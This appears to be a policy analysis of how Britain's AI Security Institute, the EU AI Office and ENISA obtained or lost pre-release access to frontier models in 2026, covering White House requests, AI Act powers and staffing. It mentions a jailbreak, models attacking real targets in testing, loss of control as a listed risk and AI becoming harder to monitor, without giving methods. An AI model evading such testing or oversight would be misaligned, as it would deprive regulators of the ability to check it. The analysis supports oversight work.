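Unlike AISI, the AI Office can fine Anthropic. In CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry, argues that placing Mythos on the European market would have exposed Anthropic to close scrutiny under the AI Act. The company may have avoided that by keeping the model in a closed preview. Ilves attributes Europe's exclusion not only to fear of fines but also to American distrust of European allies and the lack of a European body with secure facilities that companies and intelligence agencies accept.

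Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, similarly argued that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos there. Farrell points out, however, that the Act can apply early in development to a model planned for the EU market. The law firm CMS writes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that it is unclear whether the Act covered Mythos at that stage.

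The EU could not easily demand the model because Anthropic had not released it in Europe. Anthropic had not released the model to the public in Britain either, and no law there required access, but it still gave the model to AISI. Explaining that choice requires assuming that Anthropic preferred a tester without enforcement powers or one it already knew, and AISI was both.

Anthropic's eventual choice of ENISA fits the first description too, since ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, but ENISA was also the obvious EU body to receive a cybersecurity tool. The argument from market absence weakened over the summer, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release. Techzine describes Fable 5 as the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions, so withholding Mythos 5 from European officials could no longer keep the underlying model out of the European market.

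### OpenAI's offer and the August deadline

Credibility does not easily explain OpenAI's offer. The AI Office had no testing record comparable to AISI's, yet OpenAI volunteered access. OpenAI was subject to the same European law as Anthropic, so the prospect of regulation had not deterred it from making the offer.

However, the offer was much less generous than early access to an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, states that the company had released GPT-5.5 two weeks before. GPT-5.5-Cyber was in a limited preview for vetted security teams, and OpenAI intended it for businesses, national authorities and the AI Office, according to Quartz. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue* lists Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA among dozens of European companies that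 had already used GPT-5.5. A public body therefore doesn't need to be a trusted evaluator to get the same access as these companies.

The developer refused the invented ordinary team from the start of this account because expected costs of $5 million exceeded benefits of $4 million. If the developer had already released the model, a leak would do a tenth of the damage and there would be no launch to delay. The expected cost of leaks would fall from $2 million to $0.2 million, and the other costs would fall from $3 million to perhaps $1 million. Even if findings were worth only half as much after release, the benefits would be $3 million against costs of $1.2 million, and the developer would agree even though the team was no better than before.

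OpenAI also stood to gain more goodwill than usual because Anthropic was being criticized for excluding Europe. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI developers should not be the sole judges of cyber safety, at a time when Anthropic alone was deciding who could use Mythos.

So the offer doesn't show that OpenAI would have trusted the AI Office with an unreleased model, but it weakens the argument that Mythos was simply too dangerous to give to European officials. Raconteur reports that AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be the strongest model it had tested. If a developer could share a model that strong with the EU in May, danger alone can't explain why Anthropic didn't share Mythos.

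The timing raises a second difficulty. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, and the Commission confirmed ENISA's access 39 days later. According to LaCasse, Regnier had said in May that the Commission would make sure it got Mythos "if needed" once those powers began. If a legal threat produced the access, the EU did not need AISI's kind of credibility to get it.

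Anthropic made its offer two months before the AI Office's powers began, so the office could not have compelled it, though the company knew the date and may have preferred to negotiate before then. The powers could still have sped up the later talks over terms. The Commission has not said whether it used or threatened to use them. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has also not said whether political pressure led to the agreement. In its public statement, quoted in The New Indian Express, the Commission credited only "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

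On 31 August, Anthropic announced new practices that would allow outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models to resume after the summer's accidents. ENISA's access became public ten days later. The pause may not have applied to Mythos 5, which approved partners had used since June, but a company in the middle of tightening its rules probably would not have rushed to add another tester. By then Mythos 5 was also no longer Anthropic's latest work, because the company had produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

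Timing can rule out some causes. An export order issued in June did not keep the EU out in April, and powers that began in August did not force an offer in May. Timing is much less useful for choosing between causes that were present throughout. In both April and September, AISI had a good record, a long relationship with Anthropic and no power to fine anyone, and the British government was closely allied with Washington.

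The dates suggest that no single explanation covers the whole period. AISI's record and its existing relationship with Anthropic best explain why Britain was first. Washington's objections and the lack of agreed handling arrangements better explain the delay that followed. The law may have ended the talks sooner, but a dated request from the AI Office or an account of the negotiations from either side would be much better evidence of that than the 39 days.

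### Testing early and testing late

AISI's access in April differed in an important way from ENISA's in September. AISI tested Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still deciding how widely to share models of this kind. Its findings came early enough to affect the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but whether they did is not public. There is also no evidence that AISI persuaded Anthropic to restrict the Preview, since Anthropic announced the restriction six days before AISI published anything.

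ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It received GPT-6 Astra much faster, but still about a week after OpenAI released the model on 3 September. ENISA therefore had no chance to test either model for flaws before its first users had access.

The terms of access also differed. Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. In July AISI had run the same model with Anthropic's cyber filters switched off. If ENISA's version has the filters on, the agency may see many refusals and learn much less about the model's full abilities. Its results could also differ from AISI's even if neither team made a mistake.

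Late access is still worth having because defenders can use the model to look for flaws in European software. An Anthropic employee told the European Parliament in July that Glasswing's members had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the programme's first month, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Some of those flaws were in software that European banks and governments use, and during the wait no EU institution could use Mythos to look for them. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less worried, and told the May hearing that companies were successfully repairing their systems with weaker models that anyone could buy. European users also benefit when an American company repairs a flaw in a product they also use, even if no European official has seen the model that found it.

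The delay did more damage to oversight of the developer. By 10 September, AISI had seen Mythos 5 attack real people and organisations, and Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1. If ENISA finds another fault in Mythos 5, Anthropic can repair it or build a better filter for the next model, but by then its partners will have been using Mythos 5 for months. The Commission's announcement also named only ENISA, not the AI Office, which would have to act if the tests showed that Anthropic had broken European law.

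## The White House request to withhold models from Britain

While ENISA was still waiting for Mythos 5, Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to AISI. About three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. AISI still had much the same team that had tested Mythos Preview in April, so the dispute helps show how far a tester's skill can secure access when the developer's home government objects.

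### How Washington gained its hold

At the start of 2026 the US government relied on voluntary agreements for early access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs with CAISI in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements now had updated terms. These agreements let CAISI test models early, but there is no sign that they gave it any say over who else could do so.

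On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. R&D World, a trade magazine, describes its central idea as a voluntary 30-day look at frontier models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finished the framework for these reviews by early August and that it covers the models' hacking abilities. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. They asked to keep comparing versions of their models during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The AI Now Institute points out that the government did not publish the framework, so only the participating companies know its details. British officials presumably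 had to guess how long an American review would take.

The White House also showed that it could compel a developer to restrict access. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because it could not easily comply otherwise. The government cited national security and a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit, while Anthropic suggested that the jailbreak was narrow.

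The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the suspension ended the next day. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to settle the dispute. Washington therefore used the shutdown of two products to gain more of the early access that AISI had spent three years earning.

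Downing Street, then under Keir Starmer, had spent several days lobbying Washington for an exemption, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and American officials suggested that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries.

On 25 June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. One, the Office of the National Cyber Director, later made the request about AISI. Axios described the GPT-5.6 request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Although it was only a request, OpenAI could see that a competitor was already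 under an order. By 18 July, Constantin (2026) concluded in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the government had taken the decision about access away from developers.

#### CAISI's weaker position

CAISI was losing influence during the same months. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing its reports. Some officials also thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI did not stop publishing entirely, but the later model assessments NIST lists are of Chinese systems, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

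CAISI was probably the part of the American government that knew AISI's work best. The two had tested models together since 2024, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Cairncross's office has no comparable public record of working with AISI. AISI had proved itself to developers and to CAISI, but neither the developers nor CAISI made the decision in September.

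The centre also has a new name. A presidential directive of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", required federal agencies to change their terminology, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's current name and lists its duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a description that could easily cover a British law on testing.

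### Mythos 5.1 and the request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing. Its announcement, which Stan quotes, said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received it before launch, although comparable American organisations had. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

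Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving AISI access, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 in 2024. These releases contradict the FT's claim, repeated in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. The Claude 3 release also contradicts ITPro's narrower claim that Anthropic had not done so before. The difference in September was that the US government was probably involved.

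OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed to ITPro that AISI had tested it beforehand. So two American developers treated the same British team differently within days of each other. OpenAI was about to release Astra widely, though, while Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and was meant for a small group. Anthropic also had more reason to avoid trouble with Washington after the June order. It had paused outside cyber tests after the July incident and resumed them only the day before the launch, which may have prevented some early testing of Mythos 5.1. But the pause doesn't explain why Anthropic then gave the model only to American organisations.

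Politico reported the White House request on 24 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to these models. If that is right, AISI could test them after launch like any customer, but had missed the chance to find flaws beforehand. METR, an American non-profit, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, so Anthropic was still willing to let outsiders test its models early. AISI's nationality is therefore a simpler explanation for its exclusion than doubt about the value of outside testing.

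#### The reason Washington gave

The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This objection has little to do with AISI's competence. A model that finds flaws in widely used software may also find them in American government systems, and officials would want to repair those systems before anyone abroad learned of the flaws. A more skilled foreign tester would be more likely to find them, so skill could make this worry slightly worse unless Washington also trusted Britain to report flaws quickly and keep them secret.

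There was also a political objection, which better testing would not answer either. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

A senior US official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished reviewing that model. The policy may also have been newer than the official implied, or officials may have applied it inconsistently.

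Britain is usually said to have gone without access for 17 days, counted from Politico's report of the request to the Telegraph's report of its reversal. Kommersant describes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a response to the request, but the company released that model 23 days before Politico's report. If the request, or an earlier version of it, caused that decision, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

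### Why the White House reversed the request

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its position. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the change, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's account, which credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

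Diplomacy is therefore the only cause that anyone close to the events has reportedly named. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, also met Trump in New York on 22 September, but there is no public evidence that they discussed AISI. Lobbying alone had not been enough in June, but Starmer's government was then asking for an exemption that would have restored the models to British users in general. Narayan requested access only for one government laboratory. That request was much easier to grant, and Narayan could cite AISI's record to support it.

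That argument would have had some force. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said in response to the Mythos 5.1 news that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Washington would be giving up additional British-funded testing of American products. AISI also published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra during the dispute, and an American official who read them would have seen what the institute could contribute. There is no evidence that any official read them or that Narayan made this argument.

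Reuters interpreted the reversal as a sign that the administration had become more open to international safety work. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But an administration that cared more about safety might still have wanted to review models first. A general change of attitude should also have helped other allies, though the published accounts of the reversal mention only Britain.

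A more mundane explanation is that American officials had finished reviewing the September models. The request asked developers to wait for that review, so it would have no longer served a purpose for those models. However, the Telegraph's account describes a change in what developers may do with future models.

Narayan's lobbying probably mattered, and AISI's record probably strengthened the argument. If AISI had been weak, Britain would have been asking Washington for a favour and offering little in return. But no published evidence shows how much the argument mattered compared with having a minister who could get a hearing at the White House.

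#### What officials have confirmed

AISI regained access. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model after the one it had missed. This supports the Telegraph's report, though much of the rest of the story relies on the newspapers' unnamed sources.

| Event | Evidence on the record | Evidence from press reports or unnamed officials |
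|---|---|---|
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Cabinet Office statement to ITPro | – |
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release | Anthropic limited the model to US organisations; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access | Financial Times: comparable American bodies received it |
| The White House asked developers to wait | – | A senior US official spoke to Politico; a British official confirmed its report to Bloomberg |
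| Anthropic followed the request | – | Politico: it appeared to; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House reversed the request | – | Telegraph |
| Narayan's lobbying led to the reversal | – | Telegraph |
| AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release | AISI's December publication | – |

The request is well supported, because officials from both governments confirmed it and would have had different reasons to misrepresent it. The reversal is also fairly well supported, since AISI later tested Mythos 5.2, but the reason for the reversal is much less certain.

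### A legal duty to submit models

British ministers had discussed compulsory testing before September without committing to it. On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Narayan added that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In August Narayan told the Reuters reporter Sandle that the government would consider regulation if it seemed likely to help.

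The loss of Mythos 5.1 made the voluntary system harder to defend. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing. A legal duty would cover developers that had never signed an agreement. It would also help a developer that wanted to share a model when Washington had privately asked it not to, because the developer could reply that British law required it to.

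Drafting such a law would be difficult. eWEEK points out that Parliament would have to decide whether the duty covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The July incident involved such agents. A developer could satisfy a badly drafted law by providing a protected version of its model for a few days, without any information about the safeguards. Developers that now cooperate might become less generous if lawyers began managing the relationship.

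A new law could also provoke Washington. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested after the Mythos 5.1 news that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less. That is only his opinion, but CAISSI's official duties include resisting foreign regulation, so American officials might well take a similar view of compulsory testing.

Narayan did not use the dispute to propose requiring developers to submit their models. In a speech on 12 October, the minister was due to argue that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. But the amendments planned for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as Butcher describes them, would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches and would not make developers submit models.

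#### Whether a British law could bind an American developer

Parliament can impose duties on a foreign company, but enforcement depends on what the company has in Britain. The government could fine a local subsidiary or stop the company from selling there. It would have the most power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its parent company is American, and little power over a developer that had no British business or was willing to give it up.

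The outcome would also depend on whether Washington made a request or issued an order. The September request had no legal force, as far as is known, so an American company could refuse it and obey a British law without breaking American law. While the June order was in force, Anthropic could not lawfully have given Mythos 5 to British testers, even at AISI's planned San Francisco office, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A British court might excuse the company or fine it, but AISI would still not get the model.

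The earlier invented example shows how far a law might help. The better team offered the developer $12 million in expected gains at a cost of $4 million, so the developer would refuse to share if defying an American objection cost it more than $8 million. Suppose that Parliament now bars any developer that refuses testing from the British market, and that British sales bring in $100 million in profit. Sharing would then bring the developer $112 million, including the profit it keeps from those sales, so it would share unless defying the objection cost more than $108 million. If Washington threatened the company's much larger American business, the developer would leave Britain instead.

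This calculation assumes that the developer believes the threat. In June, Downing Street spent days trying to recover access to two Anthropic models. A government that wanted those models so badly would have trouble convincing Anthropic that it would ban the next one.

Britain could try to strengthen the threat by acting with other countries. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI made an agreement with Australia's institute in May and issued a joint statement with Germany in June, but both concern research and cooperation, not compulsory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, warns that Washington could see a British-led network relying on early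 access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A joint legal demand would give that impression much more strongly.

### A standing arrangement with Washington

The alternative is to agree in advance when Britain gets a model, which would directly address the American objection. The two countries could build on the 2024 agreement between their national institutes, which also covered shared access to models, according to AISI.

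That agreement did not prevent the September request. One weakness of the agreement is that Britain made it with the institute now called CAISI, while the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Any new arrangement would need to bind the White House. A treaty could do so more firmly than an agreement between agencies, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it. An executive agreement would be much quicker to make, but a later president could quickly abandon it.

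The most useful provision would be a timetable. If a developer gave American officials a model 30 days before release and they finished in 20, AISI could have the remaining ten days, which is longer than it had with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. American officials could then test first with little disadvantage to Britain. If they used all 30 days, AISI would have no time to test the model before release. A joint test would avoid this problem, and Britain could promise to report any flaw in American systems to Washington first.

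Washington might refuse because it already gets early access without giving Britain any guarantee. It might also ask for something in return, such as a right to review AISI's publications. Britain would give up a lot by agreeing, since AISI's public criticism of developers is one of the better signs of its independence.

Such a promise has little recent precedent. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that G7 countries tried to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. Britain had no exemption under the June order, despite its intelligence ties with the United States. The October reversal shows that Washington will sometimes make an exception for AISI, but not that it would make a binding promise to always do so.

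### Work that does not need early access

AISI could also become less dependent on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it could help British companies become trusted evaluators and set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure. It could also research neglected topics, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think AISI could be an honest broker on such topics because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The White House could not easily interrupt most of this work.

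The AI Security Institute (AISI) can learn a good deal from models that anyone can download. In July it reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly on cyber tasks to closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. Open models therefore give AISI a delayed but improving view of what the best closed models can do. AISI can also test closed models once they are on sale, and it could publish its GPT-6 Astra results during the September dispute without needing anything further from OpenAI.

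The case against waiting for a public release is that AISI would give up some of its most useful work. A flaw found after launch may already have done harm. AISI would also lose access to the unprotected models and safeguard details that helped it find flaws in 2025. The approach also fails when a model is not released publicly. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, so AISI could not have bought access to it.

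Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that AISI's technical staff are its most important asset and warn against spreading them too thinly. Supporting the British testing industry would also require a political decision to widen AISI's remit. McBride is more pessimistic about the current approach and calls any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". McBride made that forecast before the October reversal, which weakens it somewhat, but the reversal does not prevent another request.

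A mixture seems better than any one option. Work on open and released models would keep AISI's team useful during an interruption, and a timetable with Washington could make interruptions less frequent. A legal duty would help most against reluctant developers or informal American pressure. But Britain would have a weaker case for passing one while most developers cooperate, and passing it during a dispute with Washington would risk the access it was meant to protect.

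### Winning, keeping and regaining access

OpenAI's decision to give Britain early access to GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that AISI's credibility still had value in September. No British law required the company to share the model, and it did so after a summer of American intervention and AISI's own embarrassing incident. AISI's record was not enough to keep its access to Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic knew the institute well and had redesigned safeguards because of government testers' findings, but it released the model without AISI and, according to Politico, appears to have followed the White House request.

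The return of access is harder to interpret. AISI's record probably gave Anthropic a reason to use the institute again for Mythos 5.2. But the White House decided when AISI could return, and a British minister had to persuade it to agree.

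## The EU AI Office, its legal powers and its testing staff

Unlike AISI, the EU AI Office enforces a law, can seek large fines against a developer that refuses information or access, and acts for a much larger market than Britain's. But it does not have a large testing team with a long record. If law and market size were enough to secure access to frontier models, the office should get at least as much access as AISI now that it can use its powers.

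The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Developers had to follow the rules from August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that for the first year the Commission could not investigate them, order corrective measures or impose fines.

### From a request for documents to a recall

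Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. A model normally falls into this class if it was trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, Commission guidance lists four such risks: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Developers must test for these risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

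Enforcement usually starts with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents it must keep by law and for anything else needed to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office, can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs.

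*Article 92* lets the office evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through an API (an interface that lets software send queries to a model) or by other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

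If the AI Office only wants to check compliance, it must therefore request documents first and find them insufficient. It can skip that step when it investigates a systemic risk. The Scientific Panel can prompt such an investigation with a "qualified alert", but the office can also begin one without an alert. An alert needs at least a simple majority under the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

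Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the office's power to make a model safer depends on competent testing. A withdrawal or recall does not require such an evaluation, but the Commission would probably struggle to defend either in court without test results.

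A developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition cases.

The Commission can enforce all of these powers with fines. Under *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the Act sets the same 3% limit for all of these offences.

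### What the office can ask to see

The Act itself leaves the depth of access open. The Commission filled in the details on 20 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, had called in April for "significant improvements" to the draft. The final version took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page run by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The Commission can now demand:

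- access to the model's weights and source code;
- access to the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

AISI has never had a right to such access. British officials asked companies for model weights in 2023, and the companies refused. When Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that outside testers need the same access as employees, the Commission already had the legal power to demand it. The Commission can also require a developer to stop logging the tests. AISI had to negotiate for this, and METR could not get OpenAI to guarantee it.

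The Commission can demand only access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could challenge a demand for weights if ordinary queries would be enough. The Commission must also specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline in a formal decision. It can set minimum speeds, which would stop a developer from offering a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

Outside experts could make up for a shortage of staff. The Commission can choose them from a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or buy their services through normal EU procurement. It has to check their security arrangements and consider any contract they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

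That last check could be awkward, because the most experienced evaluators regularly work with developers. Apollo Research charges developers for evaluations, and METR has tested OpenAI's models under non-disclosure agreements. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but developers may raise concerns about an expert's independence, and they could easily do so if the expert's company earns fees from their competitors.

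### Before a model reaches the EU market

The AI Office's powers are weakest before a model's release, when AISI does much of its most useful work. Those powers apply to "providers" of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider is an organisation that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, even if free of charge.

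Two other provisions seem to leave the office with no general right to test a model before its developer releases it in the EU. The definitions in the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 92* exclude models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* cites Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market or in service.

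Some arguments support a wider reading. Farrell pointed out, in discussing Claude Mythos, that a developer's duties can begin early in development if it plans to sell the model in the EU. Most leading developers already sell other models there, which makes them providers regardless of their next model's status, so the Commission could ask how they assess that model's risks. The July regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This suggests that the Commission expects to be able to act before some releases.

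However, the AI Office can order interim measures only if there is a risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. The office would find it hard to establish either without seeing the model. Blocking a release would not give the office access to the model, though the developer might offer access to get the block lifted.

A developer might also use a powerful model inside the company for months without selling it. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply to internal use, but is unsure how it applies to general-purpose models. Until a court settles these questions, the office, like AISI, will probably need developers' agreement to see most models before release.

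### What developers promise in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers some of the period before release. It is voluntary and gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta was the best-known developer not to sign. Developers that sign can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information.

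Signatories whose models pose systemic risk promise to write a safety framework, evaluate each model before release and report the results to the office. They also promise to report serious incidents, by deadlines that depend on severity, as Christoph (2026) explains in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. The report on each model is due by its release, so the office may not learn about a serious risk until the day customers get the model.

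Under the Code, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model or they have searched early for an evaluator and failed to appoint one. But the developer picks the evaluator, which does not have to be the AI Office. A developer could therefore meet this commitment by working with METR or Apollo, and the office would learn the results from the developer's report.

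*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that a developer can satisfy the Code while disclosing little. The Code identifies the stages at which developers must disclose something, but largely lets them decide what is relevant. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, and OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task.

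Counting a model's refusals as successes on dangerous tasks is cautious, but another developer could count them as failures. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 such tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. The first method gives a score of 70% and the second gives 40%. Both developers could describe their method honestly, and a regulator comparing the two scores would still be misled unless someone on its staff noticed the difference.

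### The testing team

The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026. That is an average of nine for each of the four systemic risks. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

The unit made some strong early appointments. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, was the first member of staff. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. In 2024 the Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists for the office as a whole. But when Transformer described the office's hiring problems in autumn 2025, the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways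 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has since appointed an adviser.

Pay is one obstacle to hiring. The office's recent job advertisements had offered $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, or about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used, so the office's top advertised salary was about three-fifths of that before tax. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

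| | EU AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or technical staff | 36 in the evaluation unit (July 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (March 2026) |
| Total staff | More than 125 (autumn 2025) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000 in advertisements | Up to about $196,000 below senior leadership |
| Nationality | EU citizens only | Nearly any, for many technical roles |
| Power to fine developers | Yes, through the Commission | No |

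The first row probably exaggerates the difference in testing capacity, because many of AISI's technical staff do research other than testing new models. A team of 36 is also large enough to be useful, since AISI and METR both won access to unreleased models with technical teams of about this size.

Those teams, however, could choose what to work on, while the AI Office has to supervise every developer covered by the rules, including those that don't want supervision. In 2025 the Commission also proposed amending the Act to put the office in sole charge of supervising many AI products built by the developers of the underlying models. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for 200 across the office's safety and compliance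 units.

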